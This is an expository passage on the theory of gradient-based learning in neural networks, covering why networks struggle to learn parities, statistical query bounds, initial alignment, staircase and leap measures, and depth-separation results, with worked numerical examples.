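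Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient. Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(p_w(x)-\chi_S(x))^2$, averaged over all inputs. Its gradient is

$$\nabla F_S(w)=\mathbb E[p_w(x)\nabla p_w(x)]-\mathbb E[\chi_S(x)\nabla p_w(x)].$$

The first term is the same for every $S$. The second term has one entry per weight, and each entry is the correlation between the parity and the function $\partial p_w/\partial w_j$. Since the $2^n$ parities are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, they behave like perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of any function with all of them add up to the function's own average square. If we add this up over all the weights and write $G^2$ for $\mathbb E\|\nabla p_w(x)\|^2$, the squared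 length of the second term, averaged over the possible targets, is

$$\frac{G^2}{2^n}.$$

With 30-bit inputs and $G=1$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical length of $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003. Estimating the gradient from $B$ random examples introduces an error of roughly $G/\sqrt B$, so detecting that part takes about $2^{30}$ examples, or a billion, which is as many as there are possible inputs. The full gradient may be large, but it is nearly the same whichever parity function generated the labels. The network's architecture affects the bound only through $G$, which scales both the target-dependent part and the sampling error, so adding units or rewiring them does not help.

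Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks to compute parities of $n$ bits. Each network had one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU units, several times more than it needed to represent any such parity. Accuracy fell as $n$ grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The argument builds on Michael Kearns's proof that no statistical query algorithm can efficiently learn the class of all parities. Such an algorithm has no access to individual examples. It submits a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data, with an error of up to some tolerance $\tau$. Each entry of an averaged gradient is such a query, once its size is bounded. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives the version for a parity of $k$ bits among $n$. One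 query can distinguish only about $1/\tau^2$ candidate parities from random labels, so an algorithm that makes $T$ queries needs $T/\tau^2$ to be at least of order $n^k$. Gaussian elimination avoids the bound because it works with individual examples.

### Five bits among fifty

When $k$ is small, $n^k$ may be manageable. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five hidden bits from 50, and about two dozen examples are usually enough to determine the right one, because each label rules out roughly half of the wrong ones. But a learner that relies on correlations gets no signal from a partly correct guess, because a guess with four of the five bits right is as uncorrelated with the labels as a guess with none.

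Barak and colleagues trained networks on smaller versions of this problem, with 10, 20 or 30 bits of which two, three or four mattered. The largest has 27,405 candidate sets of bits. They tried fifteen designs, including ReLU networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units, and used batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. With the best of four learning rates, every combination reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. A single unit with a sine as its nonlinear function, which can represent every parity, also learned, so extra units were not essential.

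The number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$, which is close to the minimum required by the statistical query bound. The exponent also increased at larger $n$, so extrapolating from these runs to five bits among 50 is risky.

Accuracy typically stayed at the level of guessing for most of a run and then rose abruptly. None of a million runs succeeded almost at once, as some would have if the abrupt rise came from a random search getting lucky. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights, rather than on which examples came up. Widening the network did not keep reducing the number of steps, though it would have if each unit were a separate chance of success. However, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) found in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* that width can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

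A single ReLU unit with five input bits illustrates what happens during the plateau. Suppose all its weights are 1, the target is the parity of the first two bits, and the loss is minus the output times the label. The slope of the unit is 1 if most bits are +1 and 0 otherwise. For a relevant bit, the gradient depends on the correlation between this slope and the other relevant bit, which is 3/16. For an irrelevant bit, it depends on the correlation between the slope and the parity of that bit and the two relevant ones, which is −1/16. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ raises the two relevant weights by $3\eta/16$ and lowers the other three by $\eta/16$. The weights then show which bits are relevant, even though a single ReLU unit can't compute their parity.

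For even $k$ and odd $n$, the gap between relevant and irrelevant bits is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, and detecting it takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Barak and colleagues used this gap to prove that SGD learns such parities with one hidden layer if the initial weights are +1 or −1 in a particular symmetric arrangement and each batch has at least about $n^k$ examples. Their experiments succeeded under much looser conditions, which the proof does not cover. They also proved that the plateau is unavoidable for $k$ of at least 3 in a simplified network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums together, where nearly all the training time passes before the error drops below 49%.

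### The starting weights

Kearns's theorem implies that every statistical query algorithm fails on some parity. It does not cover a single target known in advance, such as the parity of all $n$ bits, because an algorithm could output that function directly. Yet standard networks also fail on the full parity. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved this in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian initial weights, trained by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step.

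With $k+1$ hidden units, such a network can represent the parity of any $k$ bits exactly, which makes the average of output times label equal to 1. After training, however, this average is very likely to be within $e^{-k/18}$ of zero, unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in $k$. The reason is again the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when a unit is on and 0 when it is off. For Gaussian weights, the squared correlation between this slope and the parity averages less than $6e^{-k/4}$, so the updates are almost pure noise and the weights move at random.

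The constants in the theorem are loose. With 1,000 units, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 1, it applies only to parities of more than about 2,100 bits, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw networks fail at around 30 bits. The theorem also uses the loss from the five-bit example (the negative of the output times the label) rather than the more common squared loss.

This failure depends on the Gaussian initial weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, showed that the same kind of network can learn the full parity if each initial weight in the hidden layer is +1 or −1 at random. Each hidden unit then flips the sign of the input bits that have a weight of −1 and sums the resulting bits. The flips either leave the parity unchanged or reverse it for all inputs. Since the parity of the resulting bits depends only on their sum, the unit's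 output has a correlation of order $1/\sqrt n$ with the target, instead of an exponentially small one. With about $n^4$ such units, one step of full gradient descent on the output weights is enough to classify every input correctly.

With Gaussian initial weights and everything else unchanged, training takes exponentially many steps. The two networks have the same units and connections, so neither size nor wiring explains the difference. The proof that training succeeds from ±1 weights still works if we add Gaussian noise of order $1/n$ to them, but it assumes that the function depends on all or nearly all of the bits. If the numbers of relevant and irrelevant bits both grow with $n$, training with large batches and limited precision fails from any initial weights that treat the inputs alike.

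Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a general condition in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*. For each unit $v$, they take the correlation between its output $N_v$ and the target $f$ before training, square it, and average over the random initial weights $w_0$. The initial alignment is the largest of these averages:

$$\max_v\ \mathbb E_{w_0}\big(\mathbb E_x[f(x)\,N_v(x;w_0)]\big)^2.$$

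If the target function's alignment with a randomly initialised ReLU unit shrinks faster than every power of $1/n$, noisy gradient descent cannot find even a weak approximation of the target in a polynomial number of steps. A weak approximation beats a constant guess by a margin that shrinks no faster than some power of $1/n$. The theorem covers fully connected networks of any depth and polynomial size.

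The proof uses the parity argument again. Every function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, and a target that hardly correlates with a random ReLU unit must consist almost entirely of parities of many bits. The order of the inputs makes no difference to a fully connected network with independent random weights, so if it can learn the target, it can also learn every version of the target with the inputs shuffled. These versions are nearly uncorrelated with one another, so the gradient is almost the same for all of them.

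Some functions don't have enough different shuffled versions for this to work. The full parity has only one, since shuffling its inputs changes nothing. Abbe and colleagues therefore add irrelevant inputs to bring the total to slightly more than $n$, such as $n^{1.1}$. The theorem applies to the target with these extra inputs and assumes that all the bits are uniformly random. The extra inputs can affect whether a network learns the target. One network with cosine units and ±1 initial weights learns the parity of $n$ bits, but not if the input also contains $n$ irrelevant bits. In their 2024 paper, Abbe and colleagues avoid the extra inputs by comparing the initial gradient for the target with the gradient for random labels. If the difference is exponentially small and the initial weights are Gaussian, a ReLU network does no better than guessing after polynomially many noisy steps.

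Many targets meet the requirement of initial alignment, including some hierarchical ones whose simpler parts already correlate with the label. The requirement also suggests how connections can matter before training begins. The untrained units in a convolutional network already respond to local patterns in an image, which makes them more likely to correlate with what the image shows. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, but in experiments with them, lower alignment also generally went with lower accuracy.

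### Networks with a learning algorithm built in

With the right architecture and initial weights, gradient training can learn parity on any set of input bits, even if the network's designer doesn't know which bits matter. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that for anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, there is a network of polynomial size that learns it by SGD. They build the algorithm, which for parity can be Gaussian elimination, into the wiring and the initial weights. SGD presents one example at a time, and the updates store information about it in the weights of a few special components. The rest of the network is a circuit that runs the algorithm on the stored information.

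This network has to be fairly large because learning parities in polynomial time takes a lot of memory. Gaussian elimination keeps about $n$ equations with $n$ coefficients each, which is about 10,000 bits for 100-bit inputs. Abbe and Sandon report in *On the universality of deep learning* that a network of size about $n^2$ with on the order of $\log n$ layers can learn parities in this way. A theorem of Raz implies that networks with far fewer than $n^2/\log n$ weights of ordinary precision cannot learn parities in polynomial time, even though much smaller networks can represent them.

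The construction tolerates a small error in every weight at every step, of up to $1/(n^2T)$ for $T$ examples. But it needs small batches. With batches of $m$ examples and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in the gradient, Abbe and Sandon show that the share of wrong answers is at least

$$\frac12-\frac{J}{\sigma}\Big(\frac1m+C\Big)^{1/4}.$$

$J$ is the total amount of gradient that training would accumulate on random labels, and $C$ is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random. $C$ is $2^{-n}$ for the parity of a random subset of the $n$ input bits, and 1/2,118,760 for the parity of five bits chosen at random from 50. If the batches are large enough and $J/\sigma$ grows only polynomially, the error stays close to one half for every architecture and initialization. With one example per batch, the bound no longer rules out learning.

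The 2021 paper by Abbe and colleagues describes the trade-off between batch size and precision more exactly. Suppose training clips each entry of the gradient to between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of $\rho$, and let $n$ be the number of input bits. If the batch size is below $1/(8\rho)$, some network trained by SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If it is well above $\log(n)/\rho^2$, SGD can do no more than a statistical query algorithm. With $\rho=1/1024$ and $n=50$, the first limit is 128 examples and the second is about four million. The theorems don't settle what happens between these limits. One example shifts the average of a batch of $b$ examples by roughly $1/b$, so fine enough rounding preserves information about single examples.

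Ordinary training often uses batches of a few hundred examples or fewer, so the statistical query bound does not strictly apply to much of it. This helps little in practice, because a randomly initialised network has no circuit for using the extra information in small-batch gradients.

*Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, by Goel, Kakade and colleagues, deals with this last objection. In Abbe and Sandon's network, the circuit grows with the amount of data, and the chance that random weights form it is exponentially small. Goel and Kakade's network instead repeats one small set of weights at every position in a layer and in every layer. It may have trillions of units but only a constant number of distinct weights, which act like a short computer program. Random initial weights then have a constant chance of encoding an algorithm as good as Gaussian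 elimination. The procedure finds such an algorithm in polynomial time by restarting many times and keeping the network that does best on held-out examples.

The connection pattern is decisive here because the random search would have almost no chance of succeeding without weight sharing. The method is impractical, however, because the constants in the analysis are far too large. In both constructions, gradient descent mainly stores the data and does not discover the algorithm, which comes from the designer or from the restarts.

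### The shape of the error surface

In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018), Nye and Saxe chose weights that make a deep network of S-shaped units compute the full parity as a tree, where each layer takes the exclusive-or of neighbouring pairs from the layer below. They added random noise to these weights and trained the network on 100,000 batches of 1,000 inputs. Training brought the error back to zero when the noise was small, but the network did not learn parity when the noise was larger. The results were similar for 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits.

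They then gave the network the right connections by training only the weights that are nonzero in the solution. The network now recovered from more noise, but it still failed from typical random initial weights, so the right connections alone were not enough. These experiments used one optimiser and steep S-curves, which are almost flat over much of their range, so other versions of the tree might do better.

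Training can also fail when data is unlimited. Nye and Saxe ran a similar test on the fast Fourier transform, which a deep linear network can compute with about $n\log n$ non-zero weights instead of $n^2$. They trained the network with the exact gradient, as if they had infinitely many examples. Even with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, training found the sparse solution only when the initial weights were already close to it.

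Training can get stuck in local minima, as it did in two of the exclusive-or runs by Rumelhart and colleagues, but Furman and colleagues show that a network can be hard to train even without local minima. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the vectors from the nodes below it. The node's output is linear in each vector when the others stay fixed, but not in all of them together. Such a network can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including the parity of any set of bits, so Kearns's theorem applies to it.

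Nevertheless, for every target that the network can represent, each minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squares. If the initial weights are minimum-norm, gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps them minimum-norm. From a setting that is not minimum-norm and does not compute the target, there is still a continuous path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

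Such a path may be almost flat at first. Consider the full parity of $n$ bits, with $n$ a power of two, on the same tree of exclusive-or gates that Nye and Saxe used. Furman and colleagues set every weight to ½, so that the network gives both answers equal support on every input. This is a saddle point: the gradient is zero, but some directions lead downhill. If $\theta$ is a setting at a small distance $r$ from this point, the loss at $\theta$ is lower by at most

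$$C\,r^{n/2+1},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $r$. At an ordinary saddle point, the loss can fall in proportion to $r^2$, so a move of 0.1 gives a reduction of the order of 0.01. For parity with 32 bits, the corresponding factor is $10^{-17}$.

The $n/2$ nodes at the bottom of the tree each receive two bits. As long as one of these nodes keeps its original weights, the output does not depend on that node's two bits, so it is uncorrelated with the parity. The loss therefore cannot fall until all $n/2$ nodes have changed, and the decrease is then a product of small changes at all of them. Giving the network the right connections does not remove this difficulty, which may be part of why Nye and Saxe's correctly wired networks still failed.

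Furman and colleagues do not prove that training from random weights comes close to this saddle point, or that the saddle point accounts for all the difficulty. Their theorem on local minima also depends on the tree structure and the squared loss, and ordinary networks with nonlinear units can have local minima that are not global.

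## When can training make use of depth?

Gradient descent also fails to learn functions other than the sawtooth that a deep network can represent. In several settings, if shallow networks cannot approximate a function at all, gradient descent cannot train a deep network to learn it.

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) showed this for fractals. The simplest example is the Cantor set. It starts as the interval from 0 to 1, and each of $n$ rounds removes the middle third of every remaining piece, which leaves $2^n$ short intervals. Points inside these intervals are labeled +1, and points in the gaps are labeled −1. A network of width 10 with $2n+1$ layers can represent the labels, because each block of layers folds the two halves of the set on top of each other and the next block handles both at once. With one hidden layer, the number of units has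 to grow exponentially with $n$.

Whether training succeeds depends on which gaps the negative examples come from. If they come equally from every round, a network that finds only the large gaps gets many of them right. If they all come from the last round, a network has to pick out the smallest gaps before it can do better than guessing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in this case the gradient at random initial weights is very likely to be exactly zero.

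The remaining intervals shrink so fast that a randomly initialised network is unlikely to have a bend inside any of them. Without a bend, the network's output and its derivative with respect to each weight are linear in the input on each interval. Each interval contains equal shares of positive and negative examples with the same average position, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. For a network of depth 5 and width 100, a little over 40 rounds are enough for this cancellation to occur with 99% probability. SGD would still move the weights a little, because the contributions from a finite sample never cancel perfectly, but the loss is so flat around the initial weights that these moves are unlikely to reduce it much.

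Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's experiments used a two-dimensional Cantor set built in five rounds and 50,000 training examples. When the negative examples came equally from all rounds, deeper networks were more accurate and needed fewer parameters, and a wide enough network of depth 5 had almost no error. As the negative examples shifted to later rounds, the accuracy of the best depth-5 network fell sharply. On the Sierpinski triangle, another fractal, the same shift did not affect the accuracy of wide networks, perhaps because five rounds produce relatively few pieces. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that, for every distribution, gradient-based training of a deep network fails if shallow networks do almost no better than guessing.

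### Targets that shallow networks cannot even weakly approximate

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proves part of this conjecture. It uses labels $y$ of +1 and −1 and the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the network's output. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1. The targets form a sequence $f_1,f_2,\dots$ that gets harder as $n$ grows, such as sawtooths with more and more teeth. Here, a class of networks weakly approximates the sequence if there is a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $n$, the class contains a network whose loss on $f_n$ is at most $1-1/p(n)$.

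The theorem assumes the inputs are uniform on the cube $[0,1]^d$. Suppose three-layer ReLU networks, which have two hidden layers, cannot weakly approximate the targets even when their width grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. Then gradient descent on a deep network of polynomial size, starting from standard random weights, reduces the loss by a negligible amount in any polynomial number of steps. This holds even if the deep network can represent the targets exactly.

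The proof starts from the gradient. As long as the output $g_\theta(x)$ of the deep network stays between −1 and 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight $\theta_i$ is

$$-\,\mathbb E\Big[f_n(x)\,\frac{\partial g_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\Big].$$

The gradient is therefore useful only if at least one of the functions $\partial g_\theta/\partial\theta_i$ correlates with the target. At standard initial weights, these functions are bounded and vary at a limited rate across the cube, so a three-layer network can approximate each of them by dividing the cube into small cells. If one of them correlated noticeably with the target, its three-layer approximation would too, and so would weakly approximate the target. By assumption, no three-layer network can do this. Every entry of the gradient is therefore tiny, the weights barely move, and the same argument applies at the next step.

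If each input is labelled +1 or −1 depending on which side of ½ the sawtooth lies, the labels alternate across $2^n$ stripes. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has at most $2{,}000^2$, or four million, straight pieces along a line, so its output keeps the same sign over each of at most about four million stretches. Within a stretch, neighbouring stripes cancel, leaving at most one. With $n=40$ there are about 1.1 trillion stripes, so the correlation between the network's sign and the labels is below 0.000004. Malach and colleagues extended this kind of bound to every network of polynomial width with up to $\sqrt n$ layers. Gradient descent therefore fails on the sawtooth even with an $n$-layer network that could represent it. Rescaling the gradient to a normal length would not help in practice, because the gradient is virtually zero on a real computer.

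The theorem leaves out many functions when there are many inputs. It assumes that shallow networks fail to reach a margin of $1/\alpha$, and this has to hold for widths up to $2d\,\alpha^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With one input and a margin of 1/100, that is 200 units. With the 784 inputs of a small image, it is more than $10^{1500}$. A shallow network that wide can approximate almost any reasonable function well, so the theorem only covers targets that vary exponentially fast. It does not cover the functions that Eldan and Shamir, and separately Daniely, used to separate one hidden layer from two, because shallow networks seem able to approximate those at least weakly. When Malach and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether deeper networks could learn those functions to arbitrary accuracy.

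The proof also assumes that the deep network has smooth units, which excludes ReLU, and that training uses the exact gradient, possibly with added noise. Extending it to SGD would be much harder, because SGD with one example at a time can train Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks to learn anything that is efficiently learnable.

Malach and colleagues studied statistical query algorithms, which receive only noisy averages over the data. They found that such an algorithm can efficiently find a weak approximation of every target in a class if and only if there is a fixed list of polynomially many features, chosen before the target is known, whose weighted sums weakly approximate every target. No such list exists for the parities of unknown sets of bits, even though one hidden layer can represent each of them exactly, so a shallow approximation is not enough to make a target learnable.

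### Staircases and leaps

If the bits are +1 or −1, the parity of ten bits is their product, $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared this target with a sum that contains it:

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

With 30 input bits and the same settings for both targets, a five-layer ReLU network of width 40 learned the sum to almost zero error but made no progress on the product alone. During training on the sum, the network's output first correlated with $x_1$, then with $x_1x_2$, and so on up to the ten-bit product. The sum looks harder than the product, but it was easier to learn because each term helped training find the next.

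In general, a function has the staircase property if, for every product of two or more bits it contains, it also contains that product with one bit removed. Its nonzero coefficients must also be neither too small nor too large. Abbe and colleagues proved that a deep network with sparse random connections and squaring units can learn such functions in polynomial time. The wiring rule is the same for every unit in a layer, unlike in the networks with a learning algorithm built in, where different parts do different jobs. Abbe and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary networks cannot learn a long staircase whose lower steps are missing. A statistical query algorithm can learn some of these truncated staircases by starting at the known top term and working down, so if the conjecture is right, the difficulty is specific to gradient training of ordinary networks.

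Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned the idea into a measure of difficulty. Write the target as a sum of products and add the products one at a time, in the best possible order. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product brings in. For example, take

$$x_1+x_1x_2x_3+x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7.$$

The products bring in one, two and four new bits, so the leap is 4. A full staircase has leap 1, and a product of $k$ bits by itself has leap $k$.

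They conjecture that, for almost all functions that depend on a fixed number of the $d$ input bits, an ordinary fully connected network needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps of SGD with one fresh example per step. With 100 bits, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 steps for leap 1 and a million for leap 4. Leap 4 takes longer because the initial gradient is smaller. A term $x_1$ gives the weight on the first bit a push of constant size, and once that weight has grown, a term $x_1x_2$ pushes the weight on the second bit in a similar way. For a product of four bits, the push on each relevant weight is only of order $d^{-3/2}$, or 0.001 when $d=100$, and all four weights have to grow together.

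Adding a term to the target can therefore greatly reduce the training needed. Learning the product of six bits among 100 would take about $10^{10}$ steps, but about $10^4$ are enough if the target also contains the product of the first three of those bits. In a simulation with 100 bits, Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each product including all the bits of the one before. The error fell in stages, separated by long plateaus, as the network learned one product after another.

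The proof covers networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs, a special class of targets and a modified form of SGD. The simulated network also had only one hidden layer. The leap therefore measures whether a target has a learnable order, and a target can have one without needing a deep network.

### Targets that need another layer

To show that training benefits from depth, one must prove that the deeper network learns the target and that the shallower one cannot. Safran and Lee (2022), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, did this for ball indicators, which equal 1 if the input lies within some distance $\lambda$ of the origin and 0 otherwise, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 2. Their deeper network has one hidden layer of S-shaped units, followed by a second nonlinear function that clips the output to between 0 and 1. The hidden weights keep their random initial values.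 Gradient descent trains only the layer after them and reaches any desired accuracy with polynomially many units, examples and steps.

Without the clipping at the output, a network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error of at least a constant times $1/d^4$ on certain input distributions, unless its width is exponential in the input dimension $d$. The clipping is a single nonlinear operation, so in this case adding one operation helps more than adding any feasible number of hidden units. The bound still allows a very good shallow approximation, however, since $1/d^4$ is one in a hundred million at $d=100$. For another family of distributions, Safran and Lee proved that standard gradient descent on the shallow network cannot bring the error below a fixed constant in less than exponential time.

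A second hidden layer can also reduce the amount of data. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied targets that compress a Gaussian input in stages. In their main example, the target first computes $\sqrt d$ weighted sums of the $d$ inputs. It applies the polynomial $(z^2-1)+(z^3-3z)$ to each sum, combines the results into a single number $h$, and outputs $\tanh(h)$. With $d=10{,}000$, this takes the input from 10,000 numbers to 100 and then to one. Ignoring constants, the three types of learner need the following numbers of examples:

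| Learner | Examples | What it can fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of fixed features | $d^2=10^8$ | The quadratic part of the target |
| | $d^3=10^{12}$ | The cubic part as well |
| One hidden layer | $d^{1.5}=10^6$ | A cubic polynomial in the 100 sums |
| | $d^3=10^{12}$ | The next part, of degree six in the sums |
| Two hidden layers | $d^{1.5}=10^6$ | The whole target |

A learner with fixed features has to search all 10,000 dimensions. One trained hidden layer can find the 100 relevant sums, but it then has to approximate everything else with a polynomial in those sums. A second trained layer can find $h$, which leaves only a function of one number to fit, and that takes few examples.

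The counts in the table come from a heuristic argument. The theorem states that a network with two hidden layers can learn targets of this general form under a special training schedule. The schedule trains the first layer on fresh data, resets the second and gives it one large step, and then fits the output weights. The target must also correlate with $h$ itself, which rules out parity-like targets such as the sign of a product of three such numbers. In simulations, ordinary training of all the layers at once seemed to reduce the dimension in the same way. For deeper targets, Dandi and colleagues proved only that a layer can learn its feature if the layers before it have already learned theirs perfectly.

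### Learning many levels

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, dealt with much deeper targets by supplying more information, in the form of a list of labels for each training example. The simplest labels are easy functions of the input, and every other label is an easy function of simpler ones, for instance because it depends on only a few of them. The training data do not indicate which labels are simple. The learner is a residual network, in which each block adds its result to its input, and training adjusts one block at a time. Early blocks predict the simplest labels correctly, and later blocks make those outputs more reliable, which makes the next labels easy to learn.

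The parity of 100 bits has the maximum leap on its own. If the labels also include every input bit and the parities of the first two bits, the first three and so on, each parity is a function of two simpler labels, and Daniely's theorem applies. More generally, the hierarchy can include any circuit of polynomial size, even one that needs polynomial depth. According to Daniely, earlier guarantees covered only targets that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute.

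Learning depends heavily on the extra labels, because a circuit could compute a cryptographic function, which would probably be impossible to learn from its final output alone. Daniely argues that people provide something like these labels when they name wheels and windows as well as cars, but acknowledges that in practice a training example usually comes with only one of its labels.

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for intermediate labels in one family of targets. A random hierarchy model generates data as a grammar generates sentences. It replaces the label with $s$ symbols, then replaces each of those with $s$ more, and so on for $L$ levels. Each replacement follows one of $m$ rules for that symbol, picked at random. The network has to recover the label from the final string of $s^L$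 symbols alone.

Suppose one rule turns A into BC and another turns A into DE. BC and DE are then synonyms, and replacing one with the other does not change the probability of any label. A layer that learns to predict the label from a short group of symbols gives nearly the same output for BC and DE, and usually a different output for a group that came from another symbol. The next layer can therefore treat both as A, which leaves a problem with one fewer level. The differences between groups are smallest at the bottom level, around $m^{-L/2}$, and detecting a difference that small takes about $m^L$ examples.

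Ren and colleagues proved that a convolutional network with $L$ layers can learn the model from about this many examples. The researchers who introduced these models conjectured, from experiments and a heuristic argument, that shallow networks need about $m^{s^L}$, but this has not been proved. With $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=4$, the numbers are 256 for the deep network and about 4.3 billion for shallow ones. The deep network's connections also group the symbols in the same way as the grammar from the start, so it has to learn the rules but not which symbols belong together.

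### Sixteen bits and four levels

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved both halves of a comparison for networks whose depth grows with the input. Their example is the deep quadratic function. With $d=16$ bits, it is

$$f=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt8}f_1+\tfrac12f_2+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}f_3+f_4\Big),$$

where

$$\begin{aligned}
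f_1&=x_1x_2+x_3x_4+\dots+x_{15}x_{16},\\
f_2&=x_1x_2x_3x_4+\dots+x_{13}x_{14}x_{15}x_{16},\\
f_3&=x_1\cdots x_8+x_9\cdots x_{16},\\
f_4&=x_1\cdots x_{16}.
\end{aligned}$$

Different products are uncorrelated, so the variance of $f$ is the sum of the squared coefficients. Each level contributes a quarter of it:

| Level | Bits per product | Number of products | Coefficient of each | Share of variance |
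|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.177 | 8 × 1/32 = 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.354 | 2 × 1/8 = 1/4 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 |

The bits may be paired in any order at every level, and the learner is not given the order. Each layer of the learner multiplies its inputs in pairs and fits a weight to each product. The layer then passes on the products with nonzero weights, together with the original bits.

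Layer 1 can form 120 pairs of bits. The average of $f$ times $x_1x_2$ is 0.177, whereas the average of $f$ times $x_1x_3$ is zero. With enough examples, training therefore gives a weight of 0.177 to each of the eight correct pairs and removes the other 112. The layer passes on $0.177\,x_1x_2$, $0.177\,x_3x_4$ and so on.

Layer 2 can multiply these two outputs to get $\tfrac1{32}x_1x_2x_3x_4$. The target contains this product with a coefficient of 0.25, so training gives it a weight of 8. A wrong combination, such as $x_1x_2x_5x_6$, does not correlate with $f$ and gets no weight. Layer 3 multiplies the four-bit products to get $\tfrac1{16}x_1\cdots x_8$ and its counterpart for the other eight bits, and each gets a weight of about 5.7. Layer 4 multiplies those two to get $\tfrac18x_1\cdots x_{16}$, which gets a weight of 4 and produces the last term of the target.

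Layer 2 can also form $x_1x_2$ in two ways, from the original bits or from the output of layer 1. The learner fits one weight at a time, so once one version has accounted for that term, the other has nothing left to fit and its weight stays at zero. Otherwise, copies would multiply from layer to layer and fill up the network.

Building on earlier products makes the search manageable. The learner can store 15 products besides the 16 bits, so each layer tests at most 497 combinations, including single inputs and a constant, out of 65,536 possible products. With 1,024 bits, each layer tests about 2.1 million combinations, out of $2^{1024}$ possible products. If the target were $f_4$ alone, layer 1 would find no correlation with any pair, so the later layers would have nothing to build on.

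Ren and colleagues showed that a polynomial of low degree can approximate any network of fixed depth and polynomial width, if its units are smooth and its weights are not too large. They replace the nonlinear function in each unit with a polynomial. Stacking layers multiplies the degrees, but with a fixed number of layers the resulting polynomial's degree stays far below $\sqrt d$. At least a third of a deep quadratic function's variance comes from products of $\sqrt d$ bits or more, and a polynomial of lower degree is uncorrelated with all of them. For large enough $d$, any such network therefore has a root-mean-square error of at least a quarter of the deep quadratic function's standard deviation.

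The theorem does not cover some small shallow networks that can represent the target. One hidden layer of $k+1$ ReLU units can compute the parity of $k$ bits, so 79 units are enough to compute all 15 products in the example exactly. For 1,024 bits, 11,263 units are enough. Such a network falls outside the theorem because ReLU units are not smooth and its weights are too large. With two hidden layers, the theorem lets a layer stretch its input by at most $d^{c}$, where $c$ is below 1/4,096, so even a factor of 2 is allowed only when $d$ exceeds $2^{4096}$. The theorem shows how networks with tightly controlled weights behave as $d$ grows. It does not show that shallow networks need an enormous number of units to represent the target, and it leaves open whether a shallow network with larger weights could learn it.

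### How the positive and negative results fit together

The shallow networks in the theorem cannot approximate the whole deep quadratic function, yet a deep network can learn it. This does not contradict the result of Malach and colleagues, because shallow networks can still approximate the function weakly. One hidden layer can easily compute the two-bit products, which account for $1/\log_2d$ of the variance. That is a quarter at $d=16$ and a tenth at $d=1{,}024$, still far more than a weak approximation requires. The sawtooth and the finest version of the Cantor set have no comparable part that a shallow network can easily compute.

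This explanation is an inference, because the two theorems apply to different settings and neither applies directly to the other's targets. Malach and colleagues assume a fixed number of real-valued inputs, the hinge loss and gradient descent on all the weights. Ren, Wang and Lee use a growing number of binary inputs, the squared loss and a procedure that fits one weight at a time.

Each step of learning must also make the next one detectable, so an easy first step is not enough. In the random hierarchy models, for example, recognising synonyms at one level reveals the symbols of the level above. In the function $x_1+x_2x_3\cdots x_{51}$, by contrast, a single unit can fit $x_1$, but knowing $x_1$ does not help to find the product of the other fifty bits.

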